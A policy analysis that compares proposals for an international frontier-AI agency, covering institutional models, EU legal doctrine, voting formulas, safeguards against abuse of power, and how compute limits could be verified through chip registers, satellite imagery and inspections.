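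Much of this would suit frontier AI. A compute threshold could select a few developers for direct supervision and leave the rest to national regulators, as the €30 billion threshold does for banks. Mixed teams would spread expertise to countries that have little of it. Banks pay for their own supervision through fees, and AI developers could easily afford to do the same. The ECB has more than a thousand people working on supervision, compared with the 36 reported for the AI Office's model evaluation unit.

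However, the ECB's powers come from EU law, and governments granted them during a crisis. In 2012, euro area leaders agreed to common supervision partly because their joint rescue fund could not support banks directly without it. An AI agency would need to offer something of similar value, such as access to chips or to the most capable models. Bank supervisors also have long experience measuring whether a bank has enough capital, while tests for dangerous AI are still unreliable.

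Bayer's (2025) *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would have the EU lead the creation of a global body, because of its record as a regulator and its credibility abroad. The EU could contribute legal expertise and a large market. But few frontier developers are based there, so an organisation that began with EU members alone would have to do most of its work in countries that had not joined.

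### An agency that starts with a coalition

Several published designs combine parts of these institutions. In July 2026, Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Britain, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). Both had been involved in the UN advisory body whose 2024 report declined to recommend an agency. They now argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could legislate, and that an institution should be created before a disaster.

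Chesterman and Hall expected their agency to build on the existing network of national AI testing institutes. It would maintain a shared body of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their own regulators, and give countries a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, which leaves open whether it might license a few.

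The proposal's most distinctive feature is that a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies would start the work and add members over time. Chesterman and Hall thought that waiting for every country to agree would lead to paralysis. They named Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries with the interest and ability to begin. They considered the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but thought neither should be able to delay the start.

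This is the easiest of the full designs to put into practice, because none of its listed tasks requires a state to give up power. It would also assemble the technical staff that any stronger agency would need. However, a developer could ignore it. Chesterman and Hall criticised AI companies for resisting constraints and wrote that voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority, but they did not explain how their agency would exercise such authority over a company that refused to cooperate. In a coalition without the United States and China, few frontier developers would be subject to members' laws.

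### A framework treaty with four levels of risk

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, wanted governments to agree on broad aims first and on difficult details later. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It is an outline rather than a finished treaty. States would sign a general convention and then negotiate separate agreements, called protocols, on particular problems, as they have done on climate change. The most urgent protocol would deal with public safety, and would sort AI into four levels:

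| Assessed risk to the world | Who may develop the AI |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to national rules |
| Manageable | Developers with a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

Five institutions would run this system. A political council would set the limits between the levels and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the standards, accredit national licensing bodies, and issue licences itself in countries without one. The joint laboratory would train the models too risky for companies, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The commission, agency and laboratory would play roles like those of the IPCC, ICAO and CERN, respectively.

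When scientists disagree about a model's risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. They mention nuclear power as a possible comparison. The usual limit there on the chance of severe damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council set the same limit for catastrophic harm from a licensed model, and experts' estimates for one model ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000. The developer would not get a licence, even though the lowest estimate was a hundredth of the limit. This rule gives companies a strong reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

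The system can also adapt to how AI develops. If progress is slow and safety research goes well, nearly all models might stay in the two lower levels, and the laboratory would have little to do. If progress is fast and nobody finds a reliable way to control the resulting models, most frontier work might move to the laboratory or stop.

The main problem is that the proposal depends on risk estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledged that the methods were at an early stage. A government with a leading developer would also have a lot to lose if a model were moved from the second level to the third, because the company would have to hand over its most profitable work to a joint laboratory. The outline leaves many questions to further research and negotiation, the most important of which is probably the council's voting rule.

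### A US–China agreement to halt work on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, is far more restrictive. They believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction, so they want to prevent its development rather than supervise it. One of the draft's predecessors, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

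Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so developers could keep using many existing models but could not train new ones at that scale. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Because better methods could make even small runs dangerous, members would also restrict research into more efficient training.

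To enforce these limits, members would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings within 120 days. A group counts as "large" if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who stayed below the chip limit would therefore need a very long time to break the training limit.

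An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training plans and pause runs that produced worrying results. Its director-general could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

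The vetoes would make the system strict about individual projects but much less reliable at adapting its own rules. A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so either inspector could stop it. But if the Council disagreed, an emergency limit would lapse after 30 days, just when it might be most needed. The system would also bind other members to decisions on which they had no vote, while neither of the two leading powers could outvote the other.

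The argument for this design is that a partial halt would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore wanted nearly every country to join, and expected the United States and China to have enough influence to bring this about. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path to the full agreement. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin to track AI chips at home. They would then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of major training runs, before negotiating verifiable limits.

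Even a reader who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues could object to the drawbacks of their proposed agreement, many of which they list themselves. The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and computers, though Scher and colleagues replied that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely will find these drawbacks far too great. Scher and colleagues also conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

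### The organisation that China has founded

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated global institution for AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. A year later, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Magliveras lists Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations among the signatories.

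WAICO's purposes include wider access to AI, compatible technical standards and a shared response to risks. It covers only civilian AI. A council of all members will seek consensus. If it cannot reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of the members attend. With 29 members, a meeting of 20 could adopt a decision with 14 votes.

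The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO could start quickly but with very few members. Magliveras thought it might eventually produce binding rules. For now, its listed functions cover coordination and do not include inspections, licences or orders to companies. WAICO also illustrates the risk that starting with a coalition may lead to rival coalitions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* interpreted China's plans as an attempt to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Two organisations with different standards could make a single binding agency harder to create, although they might give the two sides something concrete to negotiate about.

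### Scoring the models

The table gives rough scores to an AI agency built on each pattern, not to the original organisation. "Speed" means how quickly the agency, once running, could act against a dangerous AI system.

A designer can combine several rows. IAEA-style agreements could legally require notification and testing, and the agency could divide the work as the ECB does. Its own staff would test the few models above a threshold, and national regulators would supervise the rest. Majority votes that overrule a developer's home country could come later and cover only a few kinds of dispute, since the leading AI states would probably resist these most. A coalition could begin to recruit and train the staff before those states joined. Until they did, it could compel foreign developers only by threatening to close its members' markets to them.

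| Pattern | Binding force | Speed | Technical capacity | Acceptability to the leading AI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Medium: binds states that sign, and companies through national law | Medium: inspectors can report quickly, but states must act | High: has its own inspectors | Medium: a familiar method, but without the exemption they have for nuclear sites |
| ICAO and FATF | Low to medium: works through pressure from other states | Low: relies on periodic audits | Low: national regulators do the testing | Medium to high: companies answer only to their home regulator |
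| CERN, with a monopoly | High: bans all rival projects | High: can pause its own work immediately | High: builds the models itself | Low: they would give up national control of their best AI |
| IPCC | None: only assesses evidence | Low: publishes reports and cannot intervene | Medium: has excellent scientists but no right to test models | High: it obliges them to do nothing |
| European Data Protection Board | High: overrules national regulators | Medium: takes weeks to decide, after a long investigation | Low: depends on national regulators for evidence | Low: other countries could outvote them |
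| ECB supervision | High: gives orders directly to companies | High: permanent teams already know each company | High: has a large staff paid for by fees | Low: requires the largest transfer of power |
| Chesterman and Hall | Low: supports and advises | Low to medium: can share warnings but not stop a developer | Medium: builds on national testing institutes | Medium to high: few obligations, but they would not control its start |
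| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | High for risky AI: licences, a joint laboratory and bans | Medium: the council must agree on limits and sanctions | High: has a commission, an agency and a laboratory | Low: their companies could lose their most valuable work |
| Scher and colleagues | High: bans large training runs | High for a single run, lower for a change of rules | High: monitors chips, training and research | Low at present: each has a veto, but both must stop advancing |
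| WAICO | Low: coordinates its members | Low: has no power to intervene | Low so far: still being set up | Divided: China leads it, and Western states are unlikely to join |

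## Making decisions binding: membership, votes and courts

A coalition can close its markets to a company that defies it, but the company is legally required to obey only if a law that applies to it makes the coalition's orders binding. International agreements on AI contain very little such law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one binding instrument, the Council of Europe's convention, which binds only the states that ratify it.

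### Why EU law binds companies and governments

Two court cases from the 1960s explain much of why a company in Rotterdam has to obey a decision made in Brussels. EU member states have signed treaties that transfer certain powers to common institutions, but this alone doesn't explain it, because many other treaties also create institutions.

In September 1960, the Dutch firm Van Gend & Loos imported a chemical from Germany, and customs officials charged it a duty of 8%. The firm argued that the rate had been 3% when the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, took effect in 1958, and that Article 12 of the treaty prohibited any increase. A Dutch tribunal asked the European Court of Justice whether a company could rely on Article 12 in a national court. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued that it could not, because the article placed a duty only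 on states. In *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the court disagreed. It described the Community as a "new legal order" that gave rights to people and companies as well as states, and ruled that national courts must protect those rights, a principle lawyers call direct effect.

The following year, the Court ruled on an Italian dispute over an electricity bill. Italy had nationalised its electricity companies in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of them, claimed that the nationalisation law broke the treaty. The treaty had become part of Italian law in 1957, and a newer law normally overrides an older one. But in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the judges held that a state could not use a later national law to override a system it had accepted on the basis of reciprocity. This principle, known as primacy, stops a government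 from escaping its EU duties by passing a new law.

Direct effect applies only to rules that are unconditional and complete. Costa relied on four treaty articles, and the Court found that only two created individual rights. By the same standard, a treaty article that banned unlicensed training above 10^25 FLOP could have direct effect, while a promise to "promote safe AI" could not.

The Court of Justice also has compulsory jurisdiction. Member states accept its authority when they join, so a government cannot refuse to appear when the Commission or another state sues it. National courts can ask the Court how to interpret EU law, and then apply the answer themselves. The system depends on their cooperation, but in 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to accept a ruling by the Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases.

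The founders of a global agency could not expect to acquire these principles as the EU did. According to *Costa and the primacy of Union law*, the Court established the rule of primacy, and the EU treaties still do not contain it. Governments learned how much they had given up only after they had joined. The founders of an AI agency would have to put such principles in the treaty, where every parliament would see them before voting on it.

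### How much discretion an agency can have

EU law also limits the powers that EU institutions can delegate to an agency. The rule comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged charges under a scrap metal scheme that the Community's executive had left to separate bodies to run. Mondaq (2014) quotes the Court's distinction between "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can review against objective criteria, and a wide margin of discretion. An institution can delegate only the first kind of power, because wide discretion would let the agency make policy.

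The Court applied this Meroni doctrine to a modern agency in 2014. After the financial crisis, the EU had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Britain argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because the law set conditions for using the power and made the measures temporary. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) concluded that the judgment strengthened the legal basis for much of the EU's use of specialised agencies. Simoncini's *Eroding Meroni* (2025) argues that EU practice and the Court's own decisions have gradually weakened the doctrine.

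The doctrine offers a useful way to divide a global agency's work, though it would not apply to such an agency. Member states could set the rules by vote, and the agency's staff could apply them to particular companies. The staff would have little discretion if their power were to stop any unlicensed training run above a fixed compute threshold, but nearly complete discretion if it were to stop any model that "endangers humanity". Capability thresholds would fall in between, depending on how precisely the members specified the tests.

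### Worldwide substitutes for the EU's legal system

Each part of the EU's system has a rough equivalent in international law, but the equivalents are weaker:

| In the EU | Closest worldwide substitute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties that transfer power | A treaty that lets the agency adopt rules and issue orders | Binds only states that ratify it |
| Direct effect | A treaty duty to write the agency's rules into national law | A parliament can delay or refuse |
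| Primacy | A promise not to pass conflicting laws | National courts may apply a conflicting law anyway |
| A court with compulsory jurisdiction | A standing tribunal that members accept on joining | Members can obstruct it |
| National authorities that carry out rulings | National AI regulators and courts | The developer's home government may not want them to act |

The 2008 case of *Medellín v. Texas* shows why the duty to change national law matters. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners. The US Supreme Court accepted that the country had an international obligation to comply, but held that American courts could not enforce the ruling without an act of Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

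Members of an AI agency could avoid this problem by passing a law that gives the agency's future orders legal force. The United States and Britain have had such laws for UN sanctions since the 1940s, so their governments can apply new sanctions without asking the legislature each time. With a similar law on AI, a national regulator could enforce an order within days.

The law of the sea has an even closer parallel to direct effect. About 170 parties, including China but not the United States, have joined a UN convention that provides for a special chamber to settle disputes about mining the deep seabed. Companies can bring some cases. The convention makes the chamber's decisions enforceable in each member country as if they came from that country's highest court. However, the chamber has had very little work, so nobody knows whether a powerful government would comply with an unwelcome decision.

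A tribunal also needs protection from the agency's own members. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had one of the strongest international courts until the United States blocked new appointments to its appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019. An AI tribunal could avoid this if judges stayed in office until their successors arrived, or if members chose judges by majority vote.

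### Orders from the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind nearly every country without a new treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can order measures such as sanctions after declaring a threat to peace. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, and their duties under the Charter take precedence over their duties under other treaties.

In 2004, the Council used Chapter VII to order all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could similarly order all states to ban unlicensed AI training above a compute threshold. The order would cover even countries that had refused to join the agency.

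A decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. The Council therefore could not act against an American or Chinese developer unless that developer's government voted in favor or abstained. Its powers could help the United States and China extend an agreement to the rest of the world, but the two countries would have to reach that agreement first.

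So far the Security Council has only discussed AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four meetings between July 2023 and April 2025, none of which involved a vote. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) calls the UN, including the Security Council, "notoriously ineffective", and argues that international bodies can compel cooperation only if they control something others need. Bayer's proposed agency would control access to the interfaces that connect advanced AI models to other software. This could make it harder to refuse to cooperate, but a company that used its model only on its own computers might not need the connection.

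### Applying the EU's voting rule to the world

An agency whose members vote on its rules must decide how to count their votes. Each state has one vote on the European AI Board, but the Council of the EU, where governments vote on laws, usually takes population into account as well. A law needs the support of at least 55% of member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) notes that a proposal also passes if no more than three states fail to support it. To block a law on population grounds, opponents therefore need at least four states with over 35% of the population.

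If all 193 UN members joined an AI agency with the same rule, a proposal would need support from 107 states with 65% of the world's population. China and India together have about 35%, and the United States has about 4%. The table shows the result of a vote to lower the compute threshold, assuming that every state not listed votes in favour. The allies in the third row are the 27 EU states, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

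| Votes against | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 192 | 96% | Passes |
| United States and China | 191 | About 79% | Passes |
| United States and its 33 allies | 159 | About 86% | Passes |
| United States, China and India | 190 | About 61% | Passes, because only three states oppose it |
| United States, China, India and Tuvalu | 189 | About 61% | Fails |
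| The 87 smallest states | 106 | Over 95% | Fails, because it needs 107 states |

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but under this rule the United States and China together could not block a decision about those developers. The United States and 33 of its richest allies could not block one either, because the rule gives so much weight to population. The United States, China and India could block a decision only if a fourth country joined them, though it could be as small as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people.

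Ireland could accept being outvoted over Meta's fine because EU membership brings it many other benefits, but a single-purpose AI agency would offer the leading AI states fewer. These states would also control the courts and regulators that had to carry out the agency's decisions. A vote of 191 to 2 could therefore produce an order that was legally binding but had no practical effect.

The rule has the important advantage of giving a say to the people AI affects, wherever they live. But it wouldn't necessarily produce stricter regulation. China and India could block a lower compute threshold with the help of two other countries if the four together had more than 35% of the total population. Population is already the more important criterion in the EU, according to research described in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011).

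### Weighting votes by compute

Votes could instead reflect each country's share of the world's AI compute, much as countries with larger economies have more votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes how the IMF's Board of Governors usually needs 50% of the votes, but 85% for some important issues. The United States is the only country with enough votes to block those decisions alone.

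For AI, the choice of data would matter enormously. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put the American share of computing capacity at 46% and the Chinese share at 21%, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu was probably counting a wider range of computers. The two sets of figures would distribute power very differently:

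| Votes needed | With Epoch AI's figures | With Wu's figures |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | The United States can decide alone | Other countries can outvote the United States |
| Two-thirds | The United States can decide alone | The United States can block a decision but can't decide alone |
| 85% | The United States can block a decision, but China can't do so alone | Either country can block a decision alone |

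With Epoch AI's figures, no threshold would both stop the United States from deciding alone and let other countries overrule it. A threshold of 72% or less would let it decide alone, and any threshold above 28% would let it block decisions. The shares would also change. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expects the American share of computing power to reach 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). If it does, a 75% threshold that required the United States to find a partner in 2026 would let it decide alone by 2028.

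Weighting votes by compute would also reward countries for buying the chips that the agency was supposed to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a country might declare smuggled chips if they earned it votes. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's compute, so getting them declared could be a significant benefit, though probably not enough to justify weighting votes this way.

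Forethought defends the American majority in its joint AI project as more feasible, and argues that other countries could get most of the benefits from real influence over only a few decisions. An American majority makes sense for a project that needs American money and chips, but it is less suitable for a regulator, because the country with the most developers to regulate would have the most control over the rules.

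### Separate majorities for AI-producing and other states

Another solution is to divide members into two groups and require a majority in each. The International Seabed Authority has a similar rule. Its council needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each of several groups of states to make important decisions, according to Hadshar's *Lit review of some international organisations* (2026), an informal survey for Forethought. But Hadshar also suggests that the lack of weighted voting kept the United States from joining.

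In an AI agency, states with frontier developers could form one group and all other states the second, so that neither group could impose a rule on the other. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both votes, so each would have a veto. If it contained ten states, six of them could outvote both leading powers. Governments would therefore argue about the definition of an AI-producing state as fiercely as about the number of votes.

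A voting system also has to specify what happens when members can't agree. A deadlock stops a training run if the developer needs a licence from the members, but lets it continue if the members need a majority to order a halt. A veto is therefore much more dangerous in the second case, at least to someone mainly concerned about unsafe models.

The WTO made its rulings binding while keeping vetoes in the rest of its work. Under its dispute system, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An AI agency could use a milder version of this rule. Its technical staff could order a halt under criteria that the members had already approved, and the order would stand unless majorities in both groups overturned it. Each leading state could veto the general criteria but not their application to its own companies.

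Time limits could prevent deadlock over the criteria. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought uses as a model, had such a limit in its early years. According to Hadshar, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without Europe. An AI agency could require broad agreement at first and a smaller majority after a month or two. This would give members time to negotiate but stop a small group from delaying a decision indefinitely.

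No voting formula removes the trade-off between these systems. Hadshar's survey associates unanimity with slow decisions but high compliance, and majority voting with faster decisions but more reluctance to join. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security are also more likely to require unanimity. The United States and China would therefore probably insist on vetoes over the agency's main rules, and the founders would do better to limit the scope of those vetoes than to plan on having none.

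### Universal membership or a coalition that grows

An agency open to every country from the start would have a stronger claim to speak for the people its decisions affect. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Bayer also wants all major states to take part, including rivals. To make this possible, Bayer's proposed treaty would at first cover only catastrophic risks and would not mention human rights, on which governments disagree.

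But waiting for everyone can prevent a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and some of them have not ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications. If a treaty instead required ratification by states that together have 55% of the world's AI compute, the United States could block it by staying out, based on Epoch AI's figures.

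A coalition can start sooner and admit more countries later, as the EU did when it grew from six members to 27. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States, because they would have more bargaining power together. Scher and colleagues would instead start with the United States and China and attract other countries with incentives such as security and access to AI infrastructure.

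Starting small creates a political problem, because states that join later have to accept rules the founders wrote. Roberts and colleagues noted that states have refused to ratify some Council of Europe conventions because they did not help draft them and considered the process illegitimate. A growing coalition could reduce this problem by letting new members reopen some of the rules, or by promising a full review once membership reached a certain size. It would also have to revise its voting system, because a voting rule that works for ten similar countries may not work for a hundred.

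An agency that every UN member joined would still leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose copying the IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan, which accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement that also involves the United States.

The treaty needs a rule on leaving, whatever its starting membership. An EU member normally remains bound for two years after giving notice, while a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave after three months. Three months would be far too short for an AI agency, because training a 400-billion-parameter model on 10,000 chips takes 84 days. A state could announce its departure and have a new model ready soon after it left.

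### The danger of concentrated power

Making these arrangements more effective also strengthens a different objection, that an agency able to stop AI development anywhere in the world could abuse that power. A majority of members could use it to halt a rival's projects while ignoring their own. A company could influence the agency's staff to keep competitors out. The agency could also expand its mandate from dangerous models to political speech, or keep a ban in place long after the danger had passed.

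Some critics already distrust the UN with much smaller responsibilities. In a 2024 article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Fiona Alexander called the UN's plans for AI bodies a "power grab" and criticised officials for being secretive in preparing them. Alexander also warned that the United States and its allies feared giving authoritarian governments more influence over the technology. None of the proposed bodies could have given orders to companies, so an agency with that power would face much stronger suspicion.

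Corporate influence is at least as plausible. Bayer would include large AI companies in the organisation, partly to bring their lobbying into the open. But the Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies and civil society organisations that draws up guidance, is a discouraging precedent. According to Roberts and colleagues, the digital rights organisation Access Now left in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its member companies' attitudes. Companies can provide evidence and expertise without a vote, which seems safer for an agency that decides whether they may release their products.

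Scher and colleagues defend their own far-reaching controls by arguing that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This is a powerful argument for somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but others would see the agency's power as a definite drawback and the private concentration of power as only a speculative one.

The objection is considerably stronger against a single world laboratory than against an agency that only licenses and inspects. Members of a joint laboratory with a monopoly could use its powerful AI system against everyone else, whereas a regulator does not gain such a system by forbidding a training run.

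Supporters of binding authority propose several safeguards, including a narrow mandate that would limit the agency to frontier models and list the orders it could give. This would make it harder for the agency to regulate political speech in the name of safety. But the limits have to be difficult to change. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows the scope of "dangerous AI activities" to change while the agreement is in force, and it treats any unauthorised development above the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Both provisions would help inspectors deal with companies that look for loopholes, but they would also make the mandate easier to expand.

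Judicial review would let companies and states challenge an order before independent judges. UN Security Council sanctions lacked this safeguard in 2001, when a council committee placed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a terrorism sanctions list and the EU froze his assets. Kadi could not see the evidence or challenge it in a UN court. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because it violated his rights. If an AI agency relied on Chapter VII alone, companies could also be unable to see or challenge the evidence against them.

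Courts are slow, however, and a ruling that takes two years would be little help to a developer whose model is outdated after one year. A halt order could remain in force during an appeal, since a released model may be impossible to recall, but the tribunal would need to rule within weeks. If the agency were wrong, it could compensate the developer. Judges would also need their own technical advisers, or they might defer to the agency whenever it claimed a model was dangerous.

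Sunset clauses make powers or decisions expire unless members renew them. ESMA's emergency measures lapse after three months unless renewed. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, it required investors to disclose smaller short positions than usual. It renewed the measure several times, then let it expire after a year. For AI, Forethought would make the whole treaty temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if halts expire, a state that opposes one can wait for it to lapse and then block its renewal. It would be safer to let staff renew individual orders on fresh evidence, subject to review by the tribunal, and to reserve members' votes for renewing the agency's powers.

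If the agency published the reasons for its decisions, it would be easier to notice if it treated similar models differently. But a full explanation of why a model is dangerous could help criminals or reveal trade secrets. The agency could publish a summary immediately, give the full reasons to the developer and the tribunal, and release more once the danger had passed.

These safeguards work best against mistakes and gradual expansion. They offer less protection if the most powerful members want to misuse the agency, because those members could appoint sympathetic judges and renew expiring powers. Controlling the budget would also give them influence. In the design by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would initially pay for the whole regular budget and appoint the director-general. Funding from all members and fees from developers would spread influence more widely, as would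 fixed terms for senior staff.

The agency's dependence on national authorities is probably a stronger protection than any of these clauses. It would have no police or army, so an abusive order would achieve little if national regulators and courts refused to carry it out. This protects large countries much better than small ones, which the agency's powerful members could pressure into complying. It also means that governments could resist justified orders.

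## Checking compliance and responding to refusal

An agency that relies on national authorities must check whether they carry out its decisions and have a response ready if they don't. Better checks make it less dependent on punishment, because a government that expects others to notice a violation has less reason to commit one.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the checking in a way that resembles a financial audit. An auditor has to confirm that a company's books are accurate and that nobody keeps a second set. The agency would likewise have to confirm that the AI work developers declare follows the rules, and that nobody is using thousands of chips without declaring it. The available methods are at very different stages:

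| Method | Possible now | Needs new technology | What a determined evader could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chip sales | Tracking new chips from a small number of factories | Chips that reliably report where they are | Chips from before the register began, or smuggled ones |
| Satellite images and power data | Finding most sites with 10,000 leading chips or more | Telling small sites from ordinary buildings | A smaller site, or a large one in disguise |
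| Inspections of data centres | Counting chips and comparing them with declarations | Continuous monitoring that withstands deliberate deception | Sites that inspectors don't know about |
| Records of training runs | Reading logs that the developer supplies | Proof that the logs match what the chips did | Forbidden training presented as permitted work |
| Tests of models | Testing a model that the developer hands over | Proof that the company really uses that model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
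| Resident inspectors | Reading internal records and interviewing staff | Agreed ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI | Anything outside the inspectors' access |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Protecting informants and sharing what governments learn | Very little | A project with a small and loyal staff |

### What a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs

The agency's chance of finding a secret project depends largely on how big the project has to be. An Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers usually use for comparison, can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and perhaps half that many in a real training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's compute threshold, would therefore need:

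10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.3 million chip-days

With 10,000 chips, that takes 234 days. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast, so 10,000 of them would finish in a little over 100 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what such sites look like from outside. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. The building could be as small as 2,000 square metres, little more than a quarter of a football pitch, but it would need large water-cooled chillers or a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is suspicious. Smaller sites use the same kind of cooling equipment as many other businesses.

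| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 23 days | 6 hours | Very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 234 days | 2.3 days | Unusually heavy cooling for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 6.4 years | 23 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 64 years | 234 days | A 12-metre container with air conditioning |

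These figures are reassuring if the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips would be hard to spot, but it would need more than six years to reach that limit, and its model would be far out of date by then. The same site could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train could take only 10^24 two years later.

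The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites might find nearly every violation of the highest limit, but the agency would have to rely mainly on chip registers and informants to detect violations of the lowest. A developer could also split a training run among several small sites, and better methods for training over slow connections are making this easier.

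### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The agency could record each chip when it leaves the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten thought this would be enough to control the supply of new chips, partly because nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

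Governments could practise by checking compliance with their existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer are newer.

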